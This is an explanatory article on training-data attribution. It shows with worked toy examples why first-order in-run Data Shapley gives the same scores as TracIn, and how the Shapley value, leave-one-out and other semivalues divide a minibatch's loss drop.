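# First-order in-run Shapley values and TracIn: how the two methods relate

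## What does it mean to credit a training example, and what is the Shapley value?

Data attribution means giving each training example a number for how much it contributed to a model's behaviour. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a data market they were building with a large US hospital. Analysts pay to train models on patients' records, and the market has to divide the money fairly among the patients. People also want to use these numbers to find mislabelled examples, or to work out what a company owes the writers whose texts it trained on.

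Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, an attribution method that follows the gradients of a training run, in 2020. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, in-run Data Shapley, which starts from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group can share out what its members achieve together. The simplest version of in-run Data Shapley gives the same scores as TracIn. To see why that is surprising, we need to know how training works and what the Shapley value is.

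### One step of training

A model's parameters, written together as $w$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on an example $z$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(w, z)$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

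Going through a large dataset before every move would take too long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a minibatch $B_t$, a small random selection of training examples, at each step $t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. In practice, software averages the gradients of a batch instead of adding them, and Wang and colleagues fold the division by the batch size into $\eta_t$ to shorten the formula. A run of $T$ steps passes through parameters $w_0, w_1, \ldots, w_T$. Developers judge progress by the loss on validation examples, which they keep out of training.

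In a made-up model with a single parameter $w$, the loss on an example is half the squared distance between $w$ and the example's target, so the gradient is $w$ minus the target. The batch holds two training examples, A with target 1 and B with target 3. The validation example has target 2, the model starts at $w = 0$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradients of A and B are −1 and −3, and the update moves $w$ to 0.4. The validation loss falls from 2 to 1.28, a drop of 0.72.

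### Dividing a loss drop and predicting a removal

Crediting A and B means dividing the 0.72 drop between them, so their two shares should add up to 0.72.

Predicting what would have happened without A is different from dividing the credit between A and B. B alone would have moved $w$ to 0.3 and lowered the validation loss by 0.555, which is 0.165 less than the reduction of 0.72 from both examples. Without B, the reduction would have been 0.525 smaller. Both predictions are correct, but the two differences add up to 0.69, so they don't account for the full 0.72.

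The more examples overlap, the more the two answers differ. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a useful example, and one copy helps as much as both. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, so the right credit for each is zero if the goal is to predict the effect of removing it. If the goal is to divide the gain, the right credit for each is half the gain.

Dividing a loss drop and predicting the effect of a removal also differ in longer runs. To divide the drop, we can take the parameters that the run visited as given and share out the drop at each step. We can't take them as given when predicting a removal, because a missing example would have changed the parameters at every later step. If the toy run continues with the same batch, the gradient of B at the second step is 0.4 − 3 = −2.6. Without A, it would be 0.3 − 3 = −2.7, so B's larger update would make up for a little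 of A's missing contribution.

Most work on attribution has studied the effect of removing training examples. The simplest measure, leave-one-out, dates to the statistics of the early 1980s, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). It compares the loss of a model trained on all the data with the loss of a model trained on all the data except one example. Doing this for each of $n$ examples requires training $n + 1$ models.

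### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published a rule for division in 1953. It applies to any cooperative game, which consists of $n$ players and a utility function $U$. The utility function gives every subset of the players, or coalition, a worth: what those players would achieve by themselves. The empty coalition has worth zero. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the worth changes by $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$, and this change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions that lack $i$:

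$$\phi_i(U) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$. Each size from 0 to $n - 1$ therefore has a total weight of $1/n$, divided equally among the coalitions of that size.

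A more intuitive way to reach the same number is to have the players arrive one at a time in random order, credit each with the increase in the coalition's worth when they join, and average over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

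We can treat the toy update as a two-player game in which a coalition's worth is the drop in validation loss when only its members contribute gradients. The worth is 0.195 for A alone, 0.555 for B alone, and 0.72 for both together.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.195 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| B, then A | 0.165 | 0.555 | 0.72 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

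The shares now add up to the whole drop. Many other pairs of numbers would do that too, and the argument for this pair rests on four axioms:

- Null player: if $U(S \cup \{i\}) = U(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(U) = 0$.
- Symmetry: if $U(S \cup \{i\}) = U(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(U) = \phi_j(U)$.
- Linearity: for two utility functions and any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi_i(aU + bV) = a\,\phi_i(U) + b\,\phi_i(V)$. In data attribution this allows an analyst to score examples against each validation example separately and add the results.
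- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to $U(N)$, the worth of the full set.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, a result known as the uniqueness theorem. The proof uses the fact that every game is a sum of simpler games. In each simpler game, a coalition has a fixed worth $c$ if it includes every member of some group $T$, and worth zero otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players and receive nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to $c$. Each member of $T$ therefore receives $c$ divided by the size of $T$. By linearity, a player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simpler games.

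The toy game has three pieces: 0.195 for A, 0.555 for B, and −0.03 for the pair, because the drop from A and B together is 0.03 less than the sum of their separate drops. Splitting the −0.03 equally gives 0.18 for A and 0.54 for B, as before.

Sources list different numbers of axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original three: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. His efficiency axiom was stronger than the modern one. It required that, in any group containing every player who affects some coalition's worth, the members' values add up to the group's worth. Adding a null player to such a group doesn't change its worth, so the null player must receive zero, and no separate null-player axiom is needed.

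Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, also give three conditions, but theirs are null player, symmetry and additivity (linearity for plain sums), without efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total. They wrongly state that these three determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, and Hammoudeh and Lowd list it among the rules that do, but it is not a multiple of the Shapley value. In the toy game leave-one-out gives 0.165 and 0.525, and no single factor turns these into the Shapley values, 0.18 and 0.54. Efficiency is also needed to make the Shapley value unique.

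### Data Shapley by retraining

To apply the Shapley value to data, one has to decide what a coalition of examples achieves. Ghorbani and Zou and Jia and colleagues made the same choice in 2019. The players are training examples, and the worth of a subset $S$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone:

$$U(S) = \mathrm{Perf}(\mathcal{A}(S))$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm, which turns a dataset into a model, and $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a measure such as test accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this version retraining-based Data Shapley to distinguish it from theirs. It combines the two questions above. The scores divide the performance of a model trained on all the data, but every marginal contribution in the average compares two hypothetical training runs.

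An example has no fixed value under this definition. Ghorbani and Zou stress that its score depends on the algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A patient's record could matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network. It could also help predict whether someone develops heart disease but be little help in predicting the age at which the disease begins.

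Their experiments suggest that the scores reflect data quality. They took three datasets with mislabelled examples, trained a different kind of model on each, and inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. They found the errors after fewer inspections with Shapley scores than with leave-one-out scores, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. In another test, they trained logistic regressions to predict breast and skin cancer from the records of 1,000 patients in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Predictions got worse when they removed the highest-valued patients and retrained, and improved when they removed low-valued ones.

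The formula needs the worth of every subset, and $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets. Twenty examples have 1,048,576, and each subset requires its own training. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample. Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders of the training set, add examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop early in an order once further additions barely change performance. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that this approach, without early stopping, requires roughly $n^2$ trainings, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. Jia and colleagues found a sampling scheme that reduces the number of evaluations from the order of $n^2 \log n$ to the order of $n(\log n)^2$. For a large neural network, even a few extra trainings may be infeasible.

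Wang and colleagues' second objection is that retraining-based Data Shapley doesn't measure what an example contributed to the particular model a developer trained and released. This would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. The method measures an example's average contribution to models that the algorithm produces from various subsets of the data. Two SGD runs on the same data can end in different models, because the random starting parameters or the order of the examples differ, but Data Shapley defines one set of scores for both. Randomness also makes the estimates noisy, so scores may change considerably when an analyst repeats the calculation on the same dataset.

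Whether the averaging is a defect depends on what you want to know. Hammoudeh and Lowd call an example's average effect over repeated trainings its expected influence, and describe a case where this is the right quantity. Attackers who plant harmful examples in a training set cannot know the starting parameters or the batch order, so they need examples that do damage on average. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend the retraining version for studying a learning procedure in general, and point out that it also works for algorithms that do not train step by step. But a publisher who claims a share of the revenue from one chatbot cares much more about that chatbot than about others the same code might have produced.

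In-run Data Shapley is for that publisher. It treats each step of a single run as a game and adds up an example's Shapley values over the steps. In its first-order form, which approximates the loss as a straight line over each small step, the score comes down to a short sum. For every step that used the example, one multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of two gradients, the example's own and that of the validation example. (The dot product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results; it is positive when a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.)

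TracIn has used this sum since 2020. Its derivation tracks the validation loss from step to step and involves no players, coalitions or fairness axioms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their first-order scores are the same as TracIn's. The scores match even though the Shapley formula averages over a number of coalitions that doubles with each additional player, while TracIn considers only the updates that took place.

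## How do the two methods reach the same formula?

Both derivations take the parameters visited during training as given and divide the loss drop at each step among the training examples. TracIn approximates that drop as a sum with one term per example and credits each example with its own term. In-run Shapley treats each step as a cooperative game. If that game uses the same approximation, an example makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value for the step equals its TracIn term.

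### Following the loss through a run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took the idea for TracIn from the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to the theorem, integrating a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. Here the function is the loss on a validation example $z'$, and the path is the sequence of parameters $w_0, w_1, \ldots, w_T$. (The TracIn paper calls $z'$ the test example, although it need not come from a test set.) Because training moves in discrete steps rather than along a continuous path, a sum over steps replaces the integral.

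Suppose first that each step $t$ uses a single training example, $z_t$. The whole change in validation loss at that step then comes from that example. Garima and colleagues define the ideal score of a training example $z$ as the total drop over the steps that used it:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[ \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \right]$$

The scores of all training examples add up to exactly $\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$, the drop in the loss on $z'$ over the whole run. Each step uses one example, so each step's drop appears in exactly one score. In step order, the sum is $[\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_1, z')] + [\ell(w_1, z') - \ell(w_2, z')] + \ldots$, and every loss except the first and the last cancels.

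We can try this on the one-parameter model from the previous section, now training on one example at a time. If A comes first, it moves $w$ from 0 to 0.1, and B then moves it to 0.39. The validation loss falls from 2 to 1.805 and then to about 1.296, so A scores 0.195 and B scores about 0.509. If B comes first, B scores 0.555 and A scores about 0.117. TracInIdeal depends on the order because it describes one particular run, and the example that comes second in that run has less loss left to reduce.

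A step can also raise the validation loss. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and examples with negative scores opponents. They avoided "helpful" and "harmful" because the validation example may be mislabeled, in which case a training example that lowers its loss isn't helpful.

### From one example to a batch

TracInIdeal doesn't define scores for the individual examples in a batch. If 100 examples share an update, the validation loss changes only once. Garima and colleagues wrote that there is "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change across members of the minibatch". Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that dividing it equally, though easy to compute, would give the same score to examples that improved the prediction and examples that made it worse.

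The way round this is to approximate the loss. Over a short enough step, the validation loss changes almost as if it were a tilted plane, and the drop is the slope times the move, with the sign reversed:

$$\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') = (w_t - w_{t+1}) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z') + O\!\left(\lVert w_{t+1} - w_t \rVert^2\right)$$

The last term is the error, which shrinks with the square of the step's length. With one example per step, SGD's update is $w_{t+1} - w_t = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$. If we put this into the expansion and ignore the error, the loss drop is the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients for the validation example and $z_t$.

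For a batch of $b$ examples, the move is $-\eta_t$ times the average of their gradients. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the approximate drop also becomes a sum:

$$\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') \approx \sum_{z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Each term contains the gradient of only one training example. The exact loss change depends on all the gradients in the batch together, but its first-order part is already divided. Garima and colleagues credit each example with its own term and add up the terms over all steps that used the example. The result is the score they call TracIn:

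$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

The TracIn scores add up to the total loss drop only approximately. The approximation can be tested at any step by comparing the actual change in validation loss with the sum of the batch's terms. Both papers report that the two are close at ordinary learning rates.

A second made-up model has two parameters, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The batch holds three new training examples, A, B and C. The software averages their gradients and multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.3, so each gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the update. The validation gradient is (1, 2).

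| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 2) | TracIn score for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.4 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.1 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The approximate loss drop is 0.5, so equal shares would give each example about 0.167. C's gradient is as long as A's, so C moves the parameters just as far, but it moves them at a right angle to the validation gradient, which doesn't change the validation loss to first order.

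### Checkpoints and the single-model dot product

Calculating TracIn after training requires the parameters at every step and a record of every batch, which in effect means replaying the run. Developers usually save the parameters only now and then, at checkpoints. Garima and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, TracInCP, which uses $k$ checkpoints with parameters $v_1, \ldots, v_k$:

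$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(v_i, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(v_i, z')$$

TracInCP approximates TracIn by assuming that training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, at a constant learning rate $\eta_i$. It then replaces the parameters at the step that uses an example with those at the next checkpoint.

TracInCP gives every training example a term at every checkpoint, whichever batch it was in. The order of the examples between checkpoints no longer affects how their scores compare. Garima and colleagues consider this in one sense an improvement on the ideal score, because another run would use a different order. TracInCP can also be read as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint, so an analyst can score examples that were never in the training set.

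The formula for TracInCP has no factor $1/b$. With a constant batch size, omitting this factor does not change the rankings, but the scores add up to roughly $b$ times the loss drop.

Reducing TracInCP to one trained model and leaving out the learning rate gives the simplest score of this kind, Grad-Dot:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z, z') = \nabla \ell(w, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(w, z')$$

The idea behind Grad-Dot comes from work on similarity. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, call two inputs similar for a given network if changing the network's output on one also changes its output on the other. Let $f(x)$ be the output, a single number, for input $x$. To raise $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, one can move the parameters by $\varepsilon \nabla f(x) / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$. The same move changes the output on another input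 $x'$ by

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}$$

If the fraction is close to 1, the two outputs change together. Swapping the two inputs can change the fraction, so Charpiat and colleagues also consider two symmetric versions. One is the plain dot product $\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$, and the other is that dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

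Charpiat and colleagues use gradients of the network's output, while Grad-Dot uses gradients of the loss. They avoided the loss because they wanted a property of the network alone, and the loss also depends on the training criterion and the labels. When labels contain random errors, the loss at the end of training pushes the outputs in random directions. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that introduced in-run Data Shapley, credits Grad-Dot to Charpiat's work but defines it with the loss.

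For a model with a single output, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as the gradient of the output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Grad-Dot is therefore the similarity of the two inputs, measured by the dot product of their output gradients, multiplied by both slopes. Like TracIn, it combines how similar two examples are with how badly the model does on each. In the one-parameter model, the output is $w$ for every example, so A and B both have a similarity of 1 to the validation example. Their Grad-Dot scores at $w = 0$ are 2 and 6, because B's target is three times as far from the output as A's.

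For the three-gradient batch, Grad-Dot gives 4, 1 and 0, which are the TracIn scores before multiplication by 0.1. The two methods must rank examples the same way within a single step. Their rankings can differ over a whole run, because the gradients change as the model learns and Grad-Dot uses gradients from only one version of the model. If that is the final version, the gradients may be tiny and the scores noisy.

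### A game at every step

The Shapley value requires a coalition's worth to depend only on its members, but the result of an SGD run also depends on the order in which the examples arrive. Wang and colleagues note that the Shapley axioms don't carry over easily to worths that depend on a sequence, a problem that doesn't arise for TracIn. Previous work removed the dependence on order by averaging over all possible runs. Within one step, order has no effect because the gradients in a batch are added together.

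Wang and colleagues therefore set up a separate game for each step. The players are the examples in the batch $B_t$. A coalition $S$ makes the update alone, starting from the parameters that the real run had reached:

$$\tilde{w}_{t+1}(S) = w_t - \sum_{z \in S} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

The worth of the coalition is the resulting drop in validation loss:

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell(\tilde{w}_{t+1}(S), z')$$

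The empty coalition doesn't move the parameters, so its worth is zero. The full batch makes the actual update, so its worth is the actual drop in loss. The two-player game in the previous section was a per-step game of this kind. Its two orders of arrival differ from the two orders of training in the TracInIdeal example, because both gradients in the game are taken at $w = 0$, whereas in training the second example's gradient was computed after the first had moved $w$.

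All the random choices in the step, including the batch and any dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training), stay as they were in the run, so each coalition has one definite worth. Wang and colleagues mention a similar earlier idea from federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves. The idea was to compute a Shapley value for each round of training.

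To add up the steps, we need games with the same players, but each batch contains different examples. Wang and colleagues extend every per-step game to the full training set. An example outside the batch adds nothing to any coalition, so it is a null player and its value is zero. Its presence also leaves the other values unchanged. When players arrive in random order, a null player's arrival doesn't alter the worth, and the batch members still arrive in random order among themselves. The worth of a coalition over the whole run is the sum of its worths at the separate steps, and linearity then gives the in-run Shapley value:

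$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_z\!\left(U^{(t)}\right), \qquad \text{where } U(S) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} U^{(t)}(S)$$

Because Shapley values satisfy efficiency, the values at each step add up to the actual loss drop at that step. Summing these drops over the run cancels the intermediate losses, as in TracInIdeal, so the total is again $\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$.

For a smaller coalition $S$, each step restarts from parameters that all the data helped produce, so $U(S)$ is not the loss drop of a model trained on $S$ alone.

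The calculation so far is exact, but it is infeasible for large models. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, with batches of 16. Such a batch has 65,536 subsets, and the calculation would need the validation loss after the update from each one, at every training step.

### When every marginal contribution is the same

The remedy is the first-order expansion that TracIn uses, now applied to every coalition's update. The move for a coalition is $-\eta_t$ times the sum of its members' gradients, so its approximate worth is

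$$U^{(t)}_{(1)}(S) = \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

This is an additive game, which means that a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' separate worths. When an example $z$ joins a coalition, the terms of the other members appear both before and after, and they cancel. What remains is $z$'s own term:

$$U^{(t)}_{(1)}(S \cup \{z\}) - U^{(t)}_{(1)}(S) = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

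The right-hand side doesn't contain $S$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, and its weights add up to one, since each of the $n$ possible coalition sizes has a total weight of $1/n$. An average of equal numbers is that number. In Wang and colleagues' paper this result is Theorem 3. With the sign reversed so that a positive score means a lower validation loss, it reads:

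$$\phi_z\!\left(U^{(t)}_{(1)}\right) = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \quad \text{for } z \in B_t$$

The three-gradient batch is small enough to check in full. A can join four coalitions:

| Coalition | Worth without A | Worth with A | A's marginal contribution | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
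| B and C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/3 |

A's Shapley value is 0.4. The same check gives 0.1 for B and 0 for C, and all three values equal the TracIn scores. The number of coalitions still doubles with each additional example, but there is no need to go through them all, because an example contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins.

Wang and colleagues stress that they compute an exact Shapley value for an approximate game. Sampling coalitions keeps the exact game but only estimates its Shapley values, so two examples with equal values may get different scores by chance. With the closed form, two examples in the same batch with identical gradients always get identical scores for that step.

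The error now comes from approximating the worths. In the one-parameter model, the first-order scores are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, while the exact Shapley values are 0.18 and 0.54. The first-order scores add up to 0.8, but the loss fell by only 0.72, because the validation loss flattens as $w$ approaches the target and a linear approximation doesn't account for this.

### Lining up the two formulas

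As printed, the formulas for TracIn and first-order in-run Shapley still look different.

The two formulas have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues define worth as the new loss minus the old loss, so a helpful update has a negative worth, and the formula in their Theorem 3 begins with a minus sign. That formula would give A a score of −0.4. Their experiments evidently use the reverse convention, because they remove texts with negative scores as harmful to training. Anyone who implements the printed formula and then removes the texts with negative scores would delete the most useful data.

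TracIn also divides by the batch size $b$. In the Shapley formula, as in the SGD update of the previous section, the learning rate already includes this division. For A in the three-gradient batch, TracIn gives 0.3 × 4 / 3 and the Shapley formula gives 0.1 × 4, both of which equal 0.4. If the batch size varies during the run, each step must use its own $b$, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's version of the TracIn formula.

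Including the batch size in the learning rate also means that when only part of the batch makes the update, its gradients are still divided by the size of the full batch, as Wang and colleagues' definition implies. If we divided by the size of the coalition instead, the first-order game would no longer be additive. A alone would be worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, but A and B together only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, because adding B would halve the weight on A's gradient. The Shapley values would be about 0.69 for A, 0.02 for B and −0.21 for C, and C's value would be negative only because including C increases the divisor. These values still add up to 0.5, but they are no longer the TracIn scores. The equality therefore depends on keeping the divisor fixed.

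The sums also run over different steps. TracIn includes only the steps whose batch contained the example, while the Shapley formula includes every training step. The extra terms are zero because an example outside the batch is a null player.

With these adjustments made, the two scores are identical:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_z\!\left(U^{(t)}_{(1)}\right) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) = \text{TracIn}(z, z')$$

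Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate that applies to the averaged gradient.

Both formulas explain the loss on one validation example. For a whole validation set, Wang and colleagues add up an example's Shapley values, which they can do because Shapley values are linear. TracIn scores also add up, since each is a dot product with a validation gradient. Adding the scores therefore gives the same result as adding the validation gradients first. If the three-gradient batch has a second validation example with gradient (0, −1), A, B and C get scores of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 for it, and their totals over both validation examples are 0.3, 0 and 0.1. The two validation gradients sum to (1, 1), and the dot products of that sum with the training gradients, times 0.1, give the same totals. B's total is zero because it helps one validation example as much as it hurts the other.

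### TracIn, not TracInIdeal

Wang and colleagues' first-order score matches the first-order TracIn for minibatches described by Garima and colleagues. Wang and colleagues mistakenly call the matching score "TracIN-Ideal", and the published version of their paper repeats the error. Garima and colleagues use TracInIdeal only for the exact loss change with one example per step, and its formula contains no gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey also distinguishes the ideal score from the first-order estimate and the checkpoint version, TracInCP. Wang and colleagues seem to use "ideal" for the score that covers every training step, in contrast to TracInCP.

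TracInIdeal scores add up exactly to the loss drop, while first-order scores do so only approximately, as in the earlier example, where they gave 0.8 instead of 0.72. Both methods are also impractical, TracInIdeal because the developer must choose the validation examples before training, and first-order TracIn because it is computed afterwards and requires replaying the run.

When each batch contains a single example, TracInIdeal equals the exact in-run Shapley value, not the first-order one. The game at each step then has only one player. By efficiency, that player receives the whole worth, which is the exact loss drop at that step. Adding up these drops over the steps gives TracInIdeal.

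| | One example per step | Several examples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss change | TracInIdeal = exact in-run Shapley value | Exact in-run Shapley value; TracIn has no counterpart |
| First-order approximation | TracIn = first-order in-run Shapley value | TracIn = first-order in-run Shapley value |

The top right cell is the case where Garima and colleagues saw no obvious solution. The Shapley value is one way to divide an exact loss change among the members of a batch. If we approximate the loss by a straight line, the change is a sum of separate terms, one for each member, and each member's Shapley value is its own term.

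## What does the Shapley value decide that gradient products do not?

When several examples share an update, part of the loss drop depends on how they combine. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing that part among the examples. The first-order approximation leaves it out, so the Shapley value and several other rules all give the same sum of gradient dot products.

### The joint part of a loss drop

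Suppose a batch holds two identical records. The loss on each record and the validation loss are both $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and the model starts at $w = 0$, so each gradient is −1. Each gradient has a weight of 0.25 in the update. An update on one record moves $w$ to 0.25 and lowers the validation loss from 0.5 to 0.28125, while an update on both moves $w$ to 0.5 and lowers the loss to 0.125.

Each record's first-order score is 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.5, but the loss fell by only 0.375, so they overstate the fall by 0.125. Each record accounts for 0.03125 of this difference by itself, because the loss flattens a little even when one record makes the update alone. The other 0.0625 appears only when both records take part. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to redistribute a loss change within a minibatch, but they never had to assign this joint amount because their first-order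 formula doesn't contain it.

| Rule | Score of each record | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score (TracIn) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Drop from one record alone | 0.21875 | 0.4375 |
| Shapley value | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.15625 | 0.3125 |

The record added first lowers the loss by 0.21875, and the one added second lowers it by another 0.15625. Each record's Shapley value is the average of these two amounts. Leave-one-out scores each record as if it had been added second, so the scores add up to less than the actual drop in loss.

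In a batch of one, the example receives the whole drop and there is nothing to divide.

### Every semivalue gives the same first-order score

The Shapley value and leave-one-out both belong to a family of rules called semivalues. A semivalue averages a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. In the notation used here, the definition in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reads:

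$$\phi_i(U) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{p_{|S|}}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right], \qquad p_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} p_s = 1$$

The number $p_s$ is the total weight on coalitions of size $s$. Different choices of $p_s$ give different rules:

- Shapley value: every size has the same weight, $p_s = 1/n$.
- Leave-one-out: all the weight is on the largest coalition, so $p_{n-1} = 1$.
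- Banzhaf value: every coalition has the same weight, so $p_s = \binom{n-1}{s} / 2^{n-1}$, and middle-sized coalitions dominate because there are more of them.
- Beta Shapley: two parameters shift the weight towards small or large coalitions.

Yongchan Kwon and James Zou proposed *Beta Shapley* (2021) because they expected small coalitions to reveal the effect of a single example better. In *Data Banzhaf* (2022), Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed the Banzhaf value for data and found that its scores vary less when training is random. They later introduced in-run Data Shapley with two colleagues.

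In the first-order per-step game, these choices make no difference. An example $z$ makes the same marginal contribution, $\eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$, to every coalition. We can therefore take it outside the sum. There are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so the weights that remain add up to $p_s$ for each size and to 1 overall:

$$\phi_z\!\left(U^{(t)}_{(1)}\right) = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s} \frac{p_s}{\binom{n-1}{s}} = \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

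A first-order "in-run Banzhaf value" and a first-order in-run leave-one-out score would therefore also be TracIn. In-run leave-one-out removes an example from a single update and leaves the rest of the run unchanged, so it differs from retraining without the example. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) also uses a first-order expansion to make each step's game additive, so the choice of semivalue makes no difference there either.

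The proof requires only one property of semivalues, the dummy player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount. Every player in an additive game meets this condition. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) defines semivalues by this axiom together with linearity and symmetry. The null player axiom, which covers only players who add nothing, would not be enough, because twice the Shapley value also satisfies it but would give first-order scores twice TracIn's.

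*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) points out that efficiency normally separates the Shapley value from the other semivalues. Efficiency can't separate them in an additive game, because the players' separate worths already add up to the worth of the full batch.

Researchers disagree about whether data scores need efficiency. Wang and Jia argue that measures such as accuracy are rarely amounts of money, and that tasks such as finding bad data use only the ranking. Kwon and Zou add that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes their sum but not their order. These are good reasons to drop efficiency when cleaning a dataset, but the total matters when dividing a payment. The first-order scores are the same whether or not efficiency is required.

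### How the rules treat pairs and triples

We can find where the rules differ by splitting a game into the simpler games from the proof of the uniqueness theorem, one for each group $T$. Game theorists call the fixed worth in each simpler game the group's Harsanyi dividend. In the two-record batch, each record has a dividend of 0.21875 and the pair has one of −0.0625.

When a member of $T$ joins a coalition, it adds the dividend only if all the other members of $T$ are already there. Under the Shapley value, players arrive in random order, so a given member arrives last in $T$ with probability $1/|T|$. Under the Banzhaf value, each other player is present with probability one half, so the rest of $T$ is present with probability $(1/2)^{|T|-1}$. Under leave-one-out, everyone else is present, so the member always adds the dividend. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam,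 2026) lists the Shapley and Banzhaf weights in a study of how much each stored memory helps an AI agent.

| Size of group | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triple | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

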